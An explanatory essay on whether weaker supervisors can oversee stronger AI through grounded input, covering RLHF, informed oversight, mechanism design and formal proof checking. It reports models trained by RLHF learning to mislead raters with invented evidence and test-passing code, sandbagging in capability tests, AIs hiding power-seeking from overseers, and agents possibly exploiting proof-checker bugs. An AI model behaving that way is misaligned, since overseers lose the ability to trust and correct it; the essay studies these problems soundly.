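# Whether grounded human input can let weaker supervisors oversee stronger AI systems

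## What is a weaker supervisor, and what makes human input grounded?

Overseeing an AI system means training it, checking its output and deciding whether to accept the result. The supervisor is whoever supplies the input for those steps, whether a person, another model, or several of them together. Machine learning developed with supervisors who knew the right answers, such as people labelling photographs of cats. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, now write programs and mathematical proofs that the people responsible for them often cannot fully follow. The field usually calls this problem scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires.

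Researchers disagree about what a supervisor needs to oversee a stronger AI system. Some think the supervisor has to become more capable than the system, with help from other AIs where necessary. Others think a less capable person is enough, as long as their input is sound in itself and the system builds on it.

### How human input trains a model

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing. The resulting model continues documents more readily than it answers questions. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model at this stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a string of calendar facts. Further training, much of it with human input, turns the model into an assistant.

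*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI carried out with 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, learned to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

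It worked well. Contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

This recipe relies mainly on rankings because, as Lambert explains, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But the top-ranked answer only has to beat the others shown, and all of them may be wrong. RLHF is now one training stage among several. A newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution. Where no such check exists, training still depends on someone's opinion of the output.

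### Ratings from people who cannot check

A rater's opinion is only as reliable as their understanding of the work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that people tend to conflate under the word "reward": whether an output is correct, whether a human rater approves of it, and how the automatic stand-in for the rater scores it. Training raises the automatic score, and developers hope that correctness and human approval rise with it.

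Wen and colleagues tested that hope on two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and raters had three minutes to decide whether it was right. The passages ran to about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), more than most people can read in that time. In the second, a model wrote a program, and raters, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes to examine it, run it and try their own test cases. After RLHF, approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but correctness barely changed. Raters also became easier to fool on the reading questions, where the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other.

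Nobody had asked the models to deceive, but on the reading task they came to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. On the programming task they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests a rater would think of but failed on harder inputs. The models were small, about seven billion parameters, and raters with more time would surely have caught more. But the mechanism does not depend on model size or the time limit. It requires only a difference between what is right and what looks right to the rater, and a training process that rewards what looks right.

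### Weaker at what?

A weaker supervisor is less able to do the task in question than the system they oversee, though they may be better informed on some point. Who is weaker depends on the task, so someone who cannot supervise a proof may be the best available judge of a letter to her own sister.

A supervisor may lack skill, knowledge or time. The *Cognitive Science* section of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda describes judges who lack the skill to tell whether a program will run by reading it. A supervisor who lacks knowledge could follow the reasoning but has never studied the field or seen the rest of the codebase. The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment lacked time. An employer can make up for a lack of time, up to a point, by hiring more reviewers, but this helps much less if they all lack the necessary skill.

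By late 2026 these were ordinary working conditions. At the AI company Anthropic, the number of code changes merged each day rose from roughly 2,500 to over 30,000 between May and September (Anthropic, 2026, *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*). *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes about 90% of the code of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and calls line-by-line human review at such a pace "incredibly difficult if not impossible". The Claude Code team has moved most of the reading to machines. A classifier estimates the risk of each change and decides whether nobody, one person or two people must approve it, though some parts of the code always require a person. Between June and September the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more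 than 40%. This is fair evidence that the arrangement catches faults people notice, but it doesn't show whether the arrangement catches subtler ones, because the team undoes a change only after someone sees a problem.

In theoretical computer science, authors too may not understand the papers they submit. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in the field, writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools have made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problem or the area. The conference now asks for a video in which an author explains the result. Its previous two editions each received about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 has 1,665. Reviewers therefore have less time for each paper and less reason to assume that its author could answer their questions.

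A supervisor who is weaker in all these respects still has some advantages. The most durable is authority over the goal. Ouyang and colleagues say that their training fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. It is up to people to decide whether that was the right group, and a more capable model would not have decided it for them. Supervisors may also know facts that the system lacks, such as what a client asked for on the telephone. They can also check things in the world by running the program, opening the cupboard or asking the patient. This last advantage has shrunk as AI agents have learned to use tools. On the Claude Code team, for example, Claude runs the tests itself before any person looks at the change.

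### Grounded input

Suppose a homeowner hires an electrician to rewire her house. She cannot judge the wiring, but she can say where she wants the lights, and when the work is finished she can press each switch and see whether the light comes on. If someone shows her where to look, she can also compare the number printed on a circuit breaker with the number the building regulations give for that circuit. In each case, whether she is right does not depend on how the electrician describes the job.

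Now suppose she does none of this, and declares the wiring safe because the electrician's explanation of his work sounds sensible. Her verdict covers far more than a test of the switches would, but it adds nothing to his account, because she would have given a careless electrician the same verdict if he had told the same story.

The literature has no settled name for the difference, and "grounded input" serves here as a working term for input whose correctness does not depend on the overseen system's own account. It comes in three kinds, all of which the homeowner supplied before she took the electrician's word:

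- A **specification** fixes what counts as success, like her plan of the lights.
- An **observation** records what happened, like the result of pressing a switch.
- A **small judgment** answers a question that lies within the person's competence, like whether two numbers match.

AI work has close counterparts. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking code by reading it is tedious, while anyone with good test cases can check a program quickly. The tests are a specification, and so is the answer key to a mathematics competition. The Claude Code team's counts of undone changes and incidents are observations. Debate and amplification rely on small judgments, using AI to break a large question into pieces a person can decide. AISI describes the general idea as reducing harder problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably.

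The same act can be grounded in one setting and not in another. A contractor who picks the funnier of two limericks is making a small judgment that needs no help from the model. If she picks the better of two proofs in a field she has never studied, she is mostly reporting which one read more convincingly, but the training data stores this choice in the same format as her choice of limerick.

Grounded input can still be wrong or insufficient. The homeowner may misread the breaker, or every light in the house may come on while a bad joint overheats behind the plaster. In the programming half of the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the input was grounded but insufficient. Because their raters tended to try only a few simple tests, the researchers used a reward that checked whether a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Those tests were correct and didn't depend on the model's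 account of its own code, but there were too few of them, and training produced programs that passed them and failed the rest. The reading half went wrong for lack of grounding, because hurried raters relied on the argument of the model they were supposed to be judging. More tests would have helped with the programs, but the raters in the reading task needed a way to reach the answer without relying on the model's argument.

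### Two strategies

In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues observed that ordinary machine learning relies heavily on labellers who are more capable than the model learning from them. They sorted the proposed remedies for when a model overtakes its labellers into two kinds. One restores the labellers' advantage, and the other tries to train the model well without it.

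One strategy is to restore the supervisor's advantage by making it stronger than the system, and to keep it stronger as the system improves. These methods often use the system itself, for example by having it argue against another copy of itself in front of a human judge. They rely on the hope that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one. Radhakrishnan and colleagues use the name scalable oversight only for this strategy, though other writers use it for the whole problem.

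The alternative, called weak-to-strong generalization, is to accept that the supervisor's labels contain mistakes and to work on what the system learns from them. A capable model may already have the ability the task requires. The aim is to bring out that ability, perhaps by changing the training objective, without teaching the model to copy the supervisor's errors.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues treat strengthening the supervisor and limiting the effect of her errors as a single research direction, and want people to combine them. In one of their hybrids, a rater asks the model to criticize two answers, then chooses between them and states how confident she is in her choice. The reward model learns only from the comparisons she was sure of. The criticism makes the rater a stronger supervisor, and dropping the doubtful comparisons keeps some of her errors out of the training data.

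Grounded input is useful in both strategies. A stronger supervisor assembled from people and AIs still needs human input, and a person who isn't already an expert can supply small judgments and observations. When a system learns from flawed labels, a few sound labels matter disproportionately. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that ordinary training might still work if the labeller marked only the cases on which she was very confident. They also propose training systems in difficult fields where people can check results well, possibly cryptography, and relying on the good behaviour to carry over to similarly difficult fields where they cannot.

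The strategies differ when a system schemes, meaning that it deliberately works against its supervisors. Researchers can test either kind of method by letting an opposing team prepare a model to subvert it. A method that depends on how the system generalizes is at a disadvantage in such a test, because the opposing team has prepared the model that does the generalizing. Radhakrishnan finds it unclear how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong methods work on scheming models, but does not think the difficulty is fatal.

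## Why might a supervisor need to be more capable than the system?

Training strengthens whatever the supervisor approves of, so it helps only as far as her approval is accurate. A capable system may be able to detect faults in its work that she can't see. It also tries far more possibilities than she could, including some wrong ones that look right to her. She can't ask about a problem she doesn't know exists, and she has no reason to correct a failure she never notices. People who accept these premises conclude that she must understand the work at least as well as the system does, and must improve whenever it improves. Critics of this conclusion disagree about which premise is wrong.

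### What the system knows about its own work

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano called one part of this difficulty the informed oversight problem. An agent A receives a task x and produces an output y. An overseer B looks at both and gives a score, and A learns to produce outputs that score well. But A may know something about y that B does not. In the usual example, B asks for an original painting, and A produces a fine copy of work by an obscure artist in its training data. B can't tell from the painting that it is a copy, so B scores it highly and A learns to copy.

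Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work, says that a supervisor B gives a system A the right incentive if her score B(y) is an efficient estimate, relative to A, of the output's real value U(y). This means that A cannot predict in which direction the score will be wrong. B can misjudge many paintings and still meet this condition, but she fails it if A can predict that she will overrate copies.

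A supervisor B can misjudge the output y of a system A even when she is smarter than A, as Arbital points out. A brilliant art historian, for example, may not recognize that A copied a picture if she has never seen the original. B needs to know whatever A knows about the quality of y, but she doesn't need to understand everything about A. An analyst who fits a line to her data by linear regression probably knows every fact that the regression has picked up, even though she could not have drawn the line by eye. When A is a large model trained on more text than anyone could read, the most natural candidate for B is something at least as capable as A that can also inspect A's reasoning.

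Another idea, which Christiano raised as a possibility, is to train the agent to choose both an action and an explanation, and to reward it with the overseer's evaluation plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders argues in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that this creates a problem when a good explanation lowers the evaluation. Suppose B gives 9 points to any painting she believes is original and 3 to one she knows is a copy. If a full explanation earns a bonus of 4, A gets 7 points for admitting to a copy and 9 for hiding it. A bonus above 6 would make admitting it the better choice, but an admitted copy would then also outscore an original, which earns 9 and leaves little to explain.

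B could also refuse to reward anything she doesn't understand, but if she applied this rule strictly, she would reward nothing. Every action has many consequences she doesn't understand, and she can't tell which of them matter.

### Searching for the answer that convinces

Even a supervisor who knew everything the system knew would make mistakes, and a system that searches hard enough for high scores will find those mistakes. People learned to tell good arguments from bad ones by dealing with other people, who can think of only so many arguments to try. That experience is some reason to trust human judgment against human persuaders, but much less reason to trust it against a system that searches through thousands of times as many arguments.

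Suppose a model writes n independent answers and the supervisor picks the one she finds most convincing. Suppose also that each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being misleading, meaning wrong but more convincing to her than any correct answer. She will pick a misleading answer whenever there is at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Candidates compared | Chance that she picks a misleading answer |
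|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

The supervisor and the model are the same in every row. A colleague who tested the supervisor on randomly drawn answers would see her fooled about once in a thousand trials, and might reasonably call her reliable. But to keep the risk of a misleading answer among 10,000 candidates at 1%, such answers would have to be no more common than about one in a million. The supervisor therefore has to become about ten times harder to fool with each tenfold increase in search.

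Reinforcement learning also selects for high scores over many attempts, though it does not usually compare 10,000 finished answers. This selection may be why the hurried readers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues became easier to fool.

Selection by a fallible judge isn't always harmful. Suppose an answer's apparent quality is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with an average of zero and the same variance. An answer that appears 3 points better than average is then expected to be 1.5 points better. If the errors have ten times the variance of true quality, an answer that appears 11 points better is expected to be only 1 point better. Even then, choosing the answer that appears best beats choosing at random, and choosing from more candidates does no harm.

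The judge's errors do harm when they are much larger for some kinds of answer than for others, because the most convincing answers then come mostly from the kinds it judges worst. Early web search engines ranked pages partly by how often they contained the word the user had typed. That worked well until advertisers began filling pages with popular words. Hardly anyone had written such pages before, so an earlier test on the existing web would not have revealed the weakness.

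One reply is that a system can be useful without searching hard for answers its supervisor will rate highly. A developer can compare ten answers instead of ten thousand, or stop training once a model is about as good as a person and run many copies of it. But this gives up some of what a stronger system could offer, and training a model to be both human-level and honest may be harder than training one to get high ratings.

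Others deny that supervising a harder task requires harder judgments. A reader who checks a single step of a mathematical proof on its own is hard to mislead, and a longer proof has more steps but not necessarily harder ones. Amplification and debate try to make questions outside mathematics checkable in the same way.

### Questions nobody asks

John Wentworth (2022), in *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, describes how oversight can fail even when a system hides nothing. Suppose an agent designs a cheaper cooling system for a data centre, and the design draws so much groundwater that the neighbours' wells run dry. The operators check only the cost and the temperature, and the agent never considers the wells. A supervisor could read every line of the agent's reasoning and still miss the problem, because the reasoning doesn't mention wells.

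Perfect informed oversight would not reveal harms that the agent does not foresee, since it gives the supervisor only what the agent knows. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, a commenter called leogao separates these from harms that an AI intends and harms that it foresees but does not care about. If people could reliably get a system to report its knowledge, they would learn of the harms it foresees. Some unforeseen harms come from negligence, but others would happen however hard the system tried to avoid them, and it seems unfair to count those against a weak supervisor in particular.

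The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris suggested asking the system whether people will be happy with the outcome of its plan. Wentworth replied that people, including the data centre's operators, might be happy only because they hadn't noticed effects they would dislike. He also doubted that the answer would reflect the system's information about the world, because nobody had worked out how to train a model to answer questions from that information.

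Shlegeris objected more broadly that the dangerous thought would be present. He argued that people will be watching for an AI that tries to gain power, so an AI that succeeds has probably been thinking about what they will notice. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, agreed and added that as long as an AI runs on computers that people control, its easiest plans, such as asking for more resources, would often reveal its aims. If it avoids those plans, Shah argued, something must have steered it away, and overseers can look for that during training.

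Wentworth said he and Shlegeris disagreed because they expected different gaps in ability between AI systems and people. He expects that an AI could ignore people much as someone who knows which official to persuade can ignore a small protest outside the wrong building. Shah was more sympathetic to this view once an AI is running on computers that nobody oversees.

The objection is stronger for seizures of power than for dry wells. People already watch for seizures of power, so an AI has a reason to think about them. If nobody is watching for dry wells, the AI doesn't need to think about them, and a supervisor would have to think of that possibility herself.

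### The client who cannot tell

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) argues that people who hand over work they do not understand are limited mainly by their own ignorance, however good the expert is. The work here is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Wentworth illustrates the argument with *The Expert*, a comedy sketch in which a client asks for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink, and the expert cannot get her to see that this is impossible.

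He thinks the sketch is too optimistic because it assumes the client already has a real expert. Someone who knows nothing about a field is at least as likely to hire a confident bluffer as a real expert. In training, a rater who cannot tell expert research from a good imitation will reward both. She also won't realize that she has failed, so the usual process of finding and fixing mistakes never starts.

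Better tools can prevent some mistakes. Wentworth tells a story about an aircraft that had identical levers for the flaps and landing gear side by side, so pilots coming in to land kept retracting the gear. Putting a small rubber wheel on the gear lever solved the problem, but whoever added it had to know which mistake pilots were making. A designer of tools for overseeing AI needs the same kind of knowledge.

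His remedy is for the client to learn more about the field, and he expects even partial understanding to help. If it does, supervisors need understanding, but they don't necessarily need to be more capable than the system.

A reviewer whose review appears under the post objects that ideas are easier to understand than to invent. If that were mostly false, the reviewer argues, marketplaces of ideas would not work at all, and someone who had solved alignment could not convince anyone else. The reviewer still sees a problem with training an AI to explain its work helpfully, because developers can test its explanations only on questions they understand but would rely on it to be just as helpful in explaining research they don't. The reviewer would therefore proceed one step at a time, with strong safeguards against deception, though nobody yet knew how to build them.

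*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* proposes that AI systems start with alignment research that experiments can test, and that the results then help automate more conceptual research. On this view, experiments would reveal failures in the first stage. But failures could again go unnoticed when the work moves on to questions that experiments can't settle.

### Is checking easier than producing?

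Most of these replies depend on the claim that checking work is easier than doing it. Many everyday examples support this. A buyer who could never design a telephone can hear that it makes calls. A health ministry that couldn't develop a vaccine can still run a trial to find out whether one works. The advantage can be enormous in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof that no reader could follow.

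In both the telephone and vaccine trial examples, the person checking relies on observation, so they don't need the maker's knowledge. But someone had to invent the controlled trial before the ministry could use it. Patients who judge a treatment only by whether they feel better are easily fooled by placebos. How much easier it is to check work than to produce it therefore depends partly on the methods available, and people can improve those methods without getting better at the work itself.

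Whether a supervisor needs to be more capable also depends on what it is checking for. One call shows that a telephone can make calls, but no number of calls shows that nobody else is listening. An engineer would have to rule out every way of listening in, while a dishonest maker needs only one, so checking a product that might contain a deliberate flaw can take more skill than making it.

Checking work may be easier than producing it but still too hard for the supervisor. A research mathematician may need ten years of training to find a proof and a colleague five to follow it, but a reader with no training still can't check it. Ordinary examples of successful checking don't settle whether people can check an AI's work, because they mostly involve work that wasn't selected from thousands of attempts for how well it convinces the checker. The supervisor in the best-of-n example would do extremely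 well if the answers were sampled at random instead of selected this way.

### Executives and their engineers

Perhaps the most intuitive reply is that a supervisor doesn't need to understand the work at all. The head of an aircraft company cannot design an airliner, and most managers depend on staff who know things they don't. If supervisors had to understand the work they oversee, modern industry could hardly function.

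Executives have a lot of help, however. They buy many standard parts that other customers have already tested. Their engineers can recognize one another's mistakes, and it is obvious when an airliner can't fly. People who commission something unusual without this help often do worse. A small business owner who pays for a custom program may get one that is slow and awkward. He can see that it is slow, but he can't tell which developer would have done better, and he can't afford to hire several to find out.

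Some of what helps an executive supervise an engineer may be missing when the engineer is an AI. An executive who doubts one engineer can ask another from a rival firm, with different training and interests, whereas two copies of a model are likely to share both their mistakes and their aims. Engineers also have careers to lose, and no company trains them over millions of attempts to win one executive's approval, as developers may train a model to win the approval of its raters. Organizations show that people can manage work they do not understand when independent experts and visible results keep the workers honest, but they are poor evidence about a supervisor who has neither.

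### Setting incentives without knowing the answer

Economists study a related difficulty, the principal-agent problem, in which a principal, such as an employer, must get an agent to act in her interest. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, which Tom Davidson co-wrote, suggests using economic models to judge how plausible particular AI risks are. Economists have studied what determines agency rents, the principal's losses from failing to control the agent. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that one of Christiano's AI risk scenarios is essentially an agency problem.

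Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) formalize this approach in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. In one of their models, the correct action is a number between 0 and 1, with each value equally likely. A strong AI, the actor, sees this number. The human's loss is the square of the difference between the action taken and the correct one. The actor wants to overshoot or undershoot the correct action by a fixed amount, its bias. A weaker AI, the monitor, cannot see the correct number or do the task, but it knows the actor's bias. They suggest that the monitor might learn the bias by reading the actor's reasoning.

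Suppose the actor's bias is 0.3 and the monitor wants exactly what the human wants. If the monitor can only approve or reject the actor, approval gives the human a loss of 0.09. Rejection means always choosing 0.5, which gives an average loss of about 0.083, so the monitor rejects and the actor's knowledge is not used. If the monitor can restrict the actor's options, it forbids anything above 0.7 and the average loss falls to 0.054. If it can set rewards, it subtracts 0.6 from the actor's reward per unit of the action. This exactly cancels the actor's bias, so the actor chooses the correct number and the loss is zero, even though the monitor never learns that number.

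A monitor with its own bias is more troublesome. If it wants to overshoot by 0.1 and can set any reward, it will make even an otherwise perfect actor overshoot by 0.1. Bergemann and colleagues solve this by limiting the monitor to a menu of rewards, one for each bias the actor might have. Each reward cancels the corresponding bias and also makes two extreme actions, far outside the normal range, more attractive to the actor. The actor takes one of these only if the monitor has chosen the wrong reward.

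Suppose the upper extreme is 1.8. A monitor biased toward overshooting by 0.1 might choose the reward meant for an actor whose bias is 0.1 smaller. If it does, the actor jumps to 1.8 whenever the correct number is above 0.9, and the monitor's average loss rises from 0.01 to about 0.056. The monitor does better by choosing honestly, and the actor then does exactly what the human wants. To build the menu, the human needs only a limit on how biased the monitor could be.

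On this view, a supervisor can lack the system's knowledge of the work as long as the monitor accurately knows the actor's motives. If the monitor makes an honest mistake and underestimates the actor's bias by 0.1, the same jumps occur and the human loses about 0.081 on average, almost as much as if she had ignored the actor and always chosen 0.5.

Bergemann and colleagues call their examples deliberately stylized. A single number describes all of the actor's misalignment, the actor responds perfectly to its rewards, and the human can rule out any action she hasn't offered. A sales manager who knows that her staff exaggerate to earn commission is in a roughly similar position, but a supervisor choosing among 10,000 answers is not, because she can end up choosing a misleading answer even if the system has no motive to mislead.

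The same paper considers a designer who knows neither a model's capability nor its bias. A more capable model can pass for a weaker one by deliberately underperforming in tests (sandbagging), but a weaker model cannot fake abilities it lacks. If more capable models are less biased, the designer can give models different permissions according to the abilities they show, and do as well as if she had known both facts. If more capable models are more biased, testing does not help her, and she can do no better than to give every model the same permissions.

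## Can people oversee work they cannot follow by fixing what counts as correct?

A person who cannot follow a piece of work may still be able to say exactly what would make it correct. If a machine can then check the work against her description, she doesn't need to judge it herself. This method has gone furthest in mathematics, where in November 2026 it let people accept a proof that nobody had read.

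### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero at the negative even numbers. Mathematicians call these zeros trivial. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the function's other zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2. This conjecture, now called the Riemann hypothesis, implies the best possible limit on the error in estimating how many primes lie below a given number.

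On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. He posted a four-page note but no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The kernel applies the same fixed rules to every step, regardless of its purpose in the argument. Lean's users share a library, Mathlib, to which more than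 700 people have contributed nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

The most important human input to the Riemann proof, the formal statement of the hypothesis, was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added it, along with the theory of the zeta function. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. A number theorist can read the statement in a minute, but she also has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

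Alpöge also guided the search. In the announcement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that, at his direction, he and Claude combined two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and that he led the way to the right counterpart of that setting in the full problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) expects that Alpöge's success came partly from skill with AI and partly from better models and more computing power, but doesn't know how much each contributed.

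Alpöge's guidance did not have to be right for the proof to be trustworthy. If he had pointed Claude in the wrong direction, they would have lost time, but Lean still would not have accepted a false proof. A mistake in the statement would have been much worse, because Lean would then have certified a proof of a different statement.

### Checking 17 million lines

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof file. To check that the code proved the intended statement, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that the two matched. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages,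 then accepted the exported proof. The exported file was inert, so malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere with the checkers.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks on the university's computers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations behind them. Rubinstein used Claude Code to run these checks, so Claude helped to check its own proof. That would be worrying if his were the only check, but others had checked the proof separately, and he published his scripts so that anyone can repeat his work.

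On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Its theorem statements are identical to the original's, so nobody had to vet them again. Rubinstein checked this version with six kernels, and all six accepted it.

Nobody had to outthink Claude. Unlike a supervisor's choice of the most convincing answer among many, a proof checker's kernel gives a result that doesn't depend on how convincing a proof is, so a subtle false proof is no more likely to pass than a clumsy one. A system could still exploit a bug in the checker.

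In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that some people wondered whether an agent might exploit one in a proof checker instead of writing the proof it had been asked for. He has not seen an agent try this unprompted, but there was a short spike of newly found bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers. One defence is to use many checkers, since a false proof would then have to get past all of them. Breitner also created con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. It was one of the checkers the communities ran on the Riemann proof.

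The people who accepted the proof did not yet understand it. By November 22, Rubinstein had produced a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Persiflage, who tells students that understanding is the goal of mathematics, looks forward to learning how the proof works. The checks could confirm only that the theorem was true, because the specification required nothing more.

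### Why a weak checker can be enough

Lean's kernel is simple but thorough, because it goes through every step. Other checks skip most of the work and are still reliable.

Suppose a powerful computer multiplies two matrices, A and B, and reports that the product is C. Each matrix is a table of numbers with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Redoing the calculation by the standard method takes a billion multiplications. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a test that needs far fewer. The checker tosses a coin 1,000 times to make a list r of zeros and ones, works out A(Br) and Cr, and compares the two. If C is right, they must agree. Each round of the test multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes about 3 million multiplications in total.

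A wrong product fails a round at least half the time. Let D = AB − C be the matrix of errors. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry Dᵢⱼ in row i and column j. C passes only if every entry of Dr is zero, including the i-th. Suppose the checker tosses the coin for the j-th entry of r last. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the i-th entry of Dr by Dᵢⱼ, which isn't zero, so at most one of the two outcomes lets C pass.

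For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The bottom-right entry of AB is 50, but the computer's answer, C, has 51 there. If r is (0, 1), then A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the checker catches the error. If r is (1, 0), both are (19, 43), and the checker misses it.

Each further round, with fresh coin tosses, at least halves the chance of missing an error. After 20 rounds, the checker misses a wrong product at most about once in a million times, and it has done 6% of the work of multiplying the matrices again. A supervisor comparing 10,000 answers could tolerate misleading ones only at roughly that rate. She could need years of study to become ten times harder to fool, while Freivalds' checker needs only three or four more rounds.

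The checker must toss the coins after the computer has answered. If the computer received r = (1, 0) before answering, it could put any numbers in the second column and still pass. The two simple tests that Wen and colleagues used to reward programs had the same weakness, because they did not change during training and the model could adapt to them.

### Questioning a model

Freivalds' test belongs to the wider theory of interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover she does not trust. A good protocol lets an honest prover convince her of a true claim, but gives a dishonest prover very little chance of convincing her of a false one, however it answers. Debate between AI systems draws on the same theory.

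*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies it to a person questioning a language model about an answer she could not have produced. In each round she asks for some detail and checks the reply, while the claim stays fixed. Each passed check adds evidence, and she accepts the claim once the total reaches a threshold set in advance. She rejects it as soon as a check fails, or if she runs out of rounds. Only passed checks add to the total, so a fluent explanation that she can't check doesn't raise it.

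In one of their examples, an organizer reviews a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. The schedule has to meet J requirements about speakers and rooms, and she can check any one of them against fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict, checking one requirement at random will catch it with probability at least 1/J.

However, the model's answers may affect what she asks next. If the schedule has a conflict in the afternoon, the model could mention a difficulty with the morning sessions, and she might then ask only about the morning. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the error bound to hold after every possible dialogue history. She can meet this requirement by fixing, before each round, the probability of making a completely random check. If that probability is one half and she follows her curiosity the rest of the time, a faulty schedule has at least a 1 in 2J chance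 of failing each round, whatever the model has said.

Given such bounds, they prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a level chosen in advance, whatever strategy the model uses. Unlike the classical theory, their version allows for a person who makes mistakes, which is a reason to limit the number of questions. Suppose someone runs Freivalds' test by hand and makes an error in 2% of rounds. Going from five rounds to 20 lowers her chance of accepting a wrong product from at most 4% to at most about two in a million, but it raises her chance of rejecting a right one from at most 10% to as much as a third.

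How well random checks work depends on the structure of the task. If a schedule breaks one of 100 requirements, the organizer needs about 300 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding the conflict, so she would do better to check all 100 once. Spot checks of a matrix product would also probably miss one wrong entry among a million. Freivalds' test works because every round mixes all the entries, which gives a single error anywhere an even chance of showing up. Few everyday claims have such a test, and Zhang and colleagues leave it to be supplied for each application.

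They also ran simulations on difficult science and general knowledge questions, with a second language model doing the questioning. Answers that survived without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others. No people took part, so it is still unknown how reliably a person would carry out the checks.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

None of this helps if the specification is wrong. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives short Lean code for the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false.

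That mistake is fairly harmless, because no proof of a false statement would compile. A formal statement that is true but weaker than readers suppose is more dangerous. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, 290 theorems came with code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

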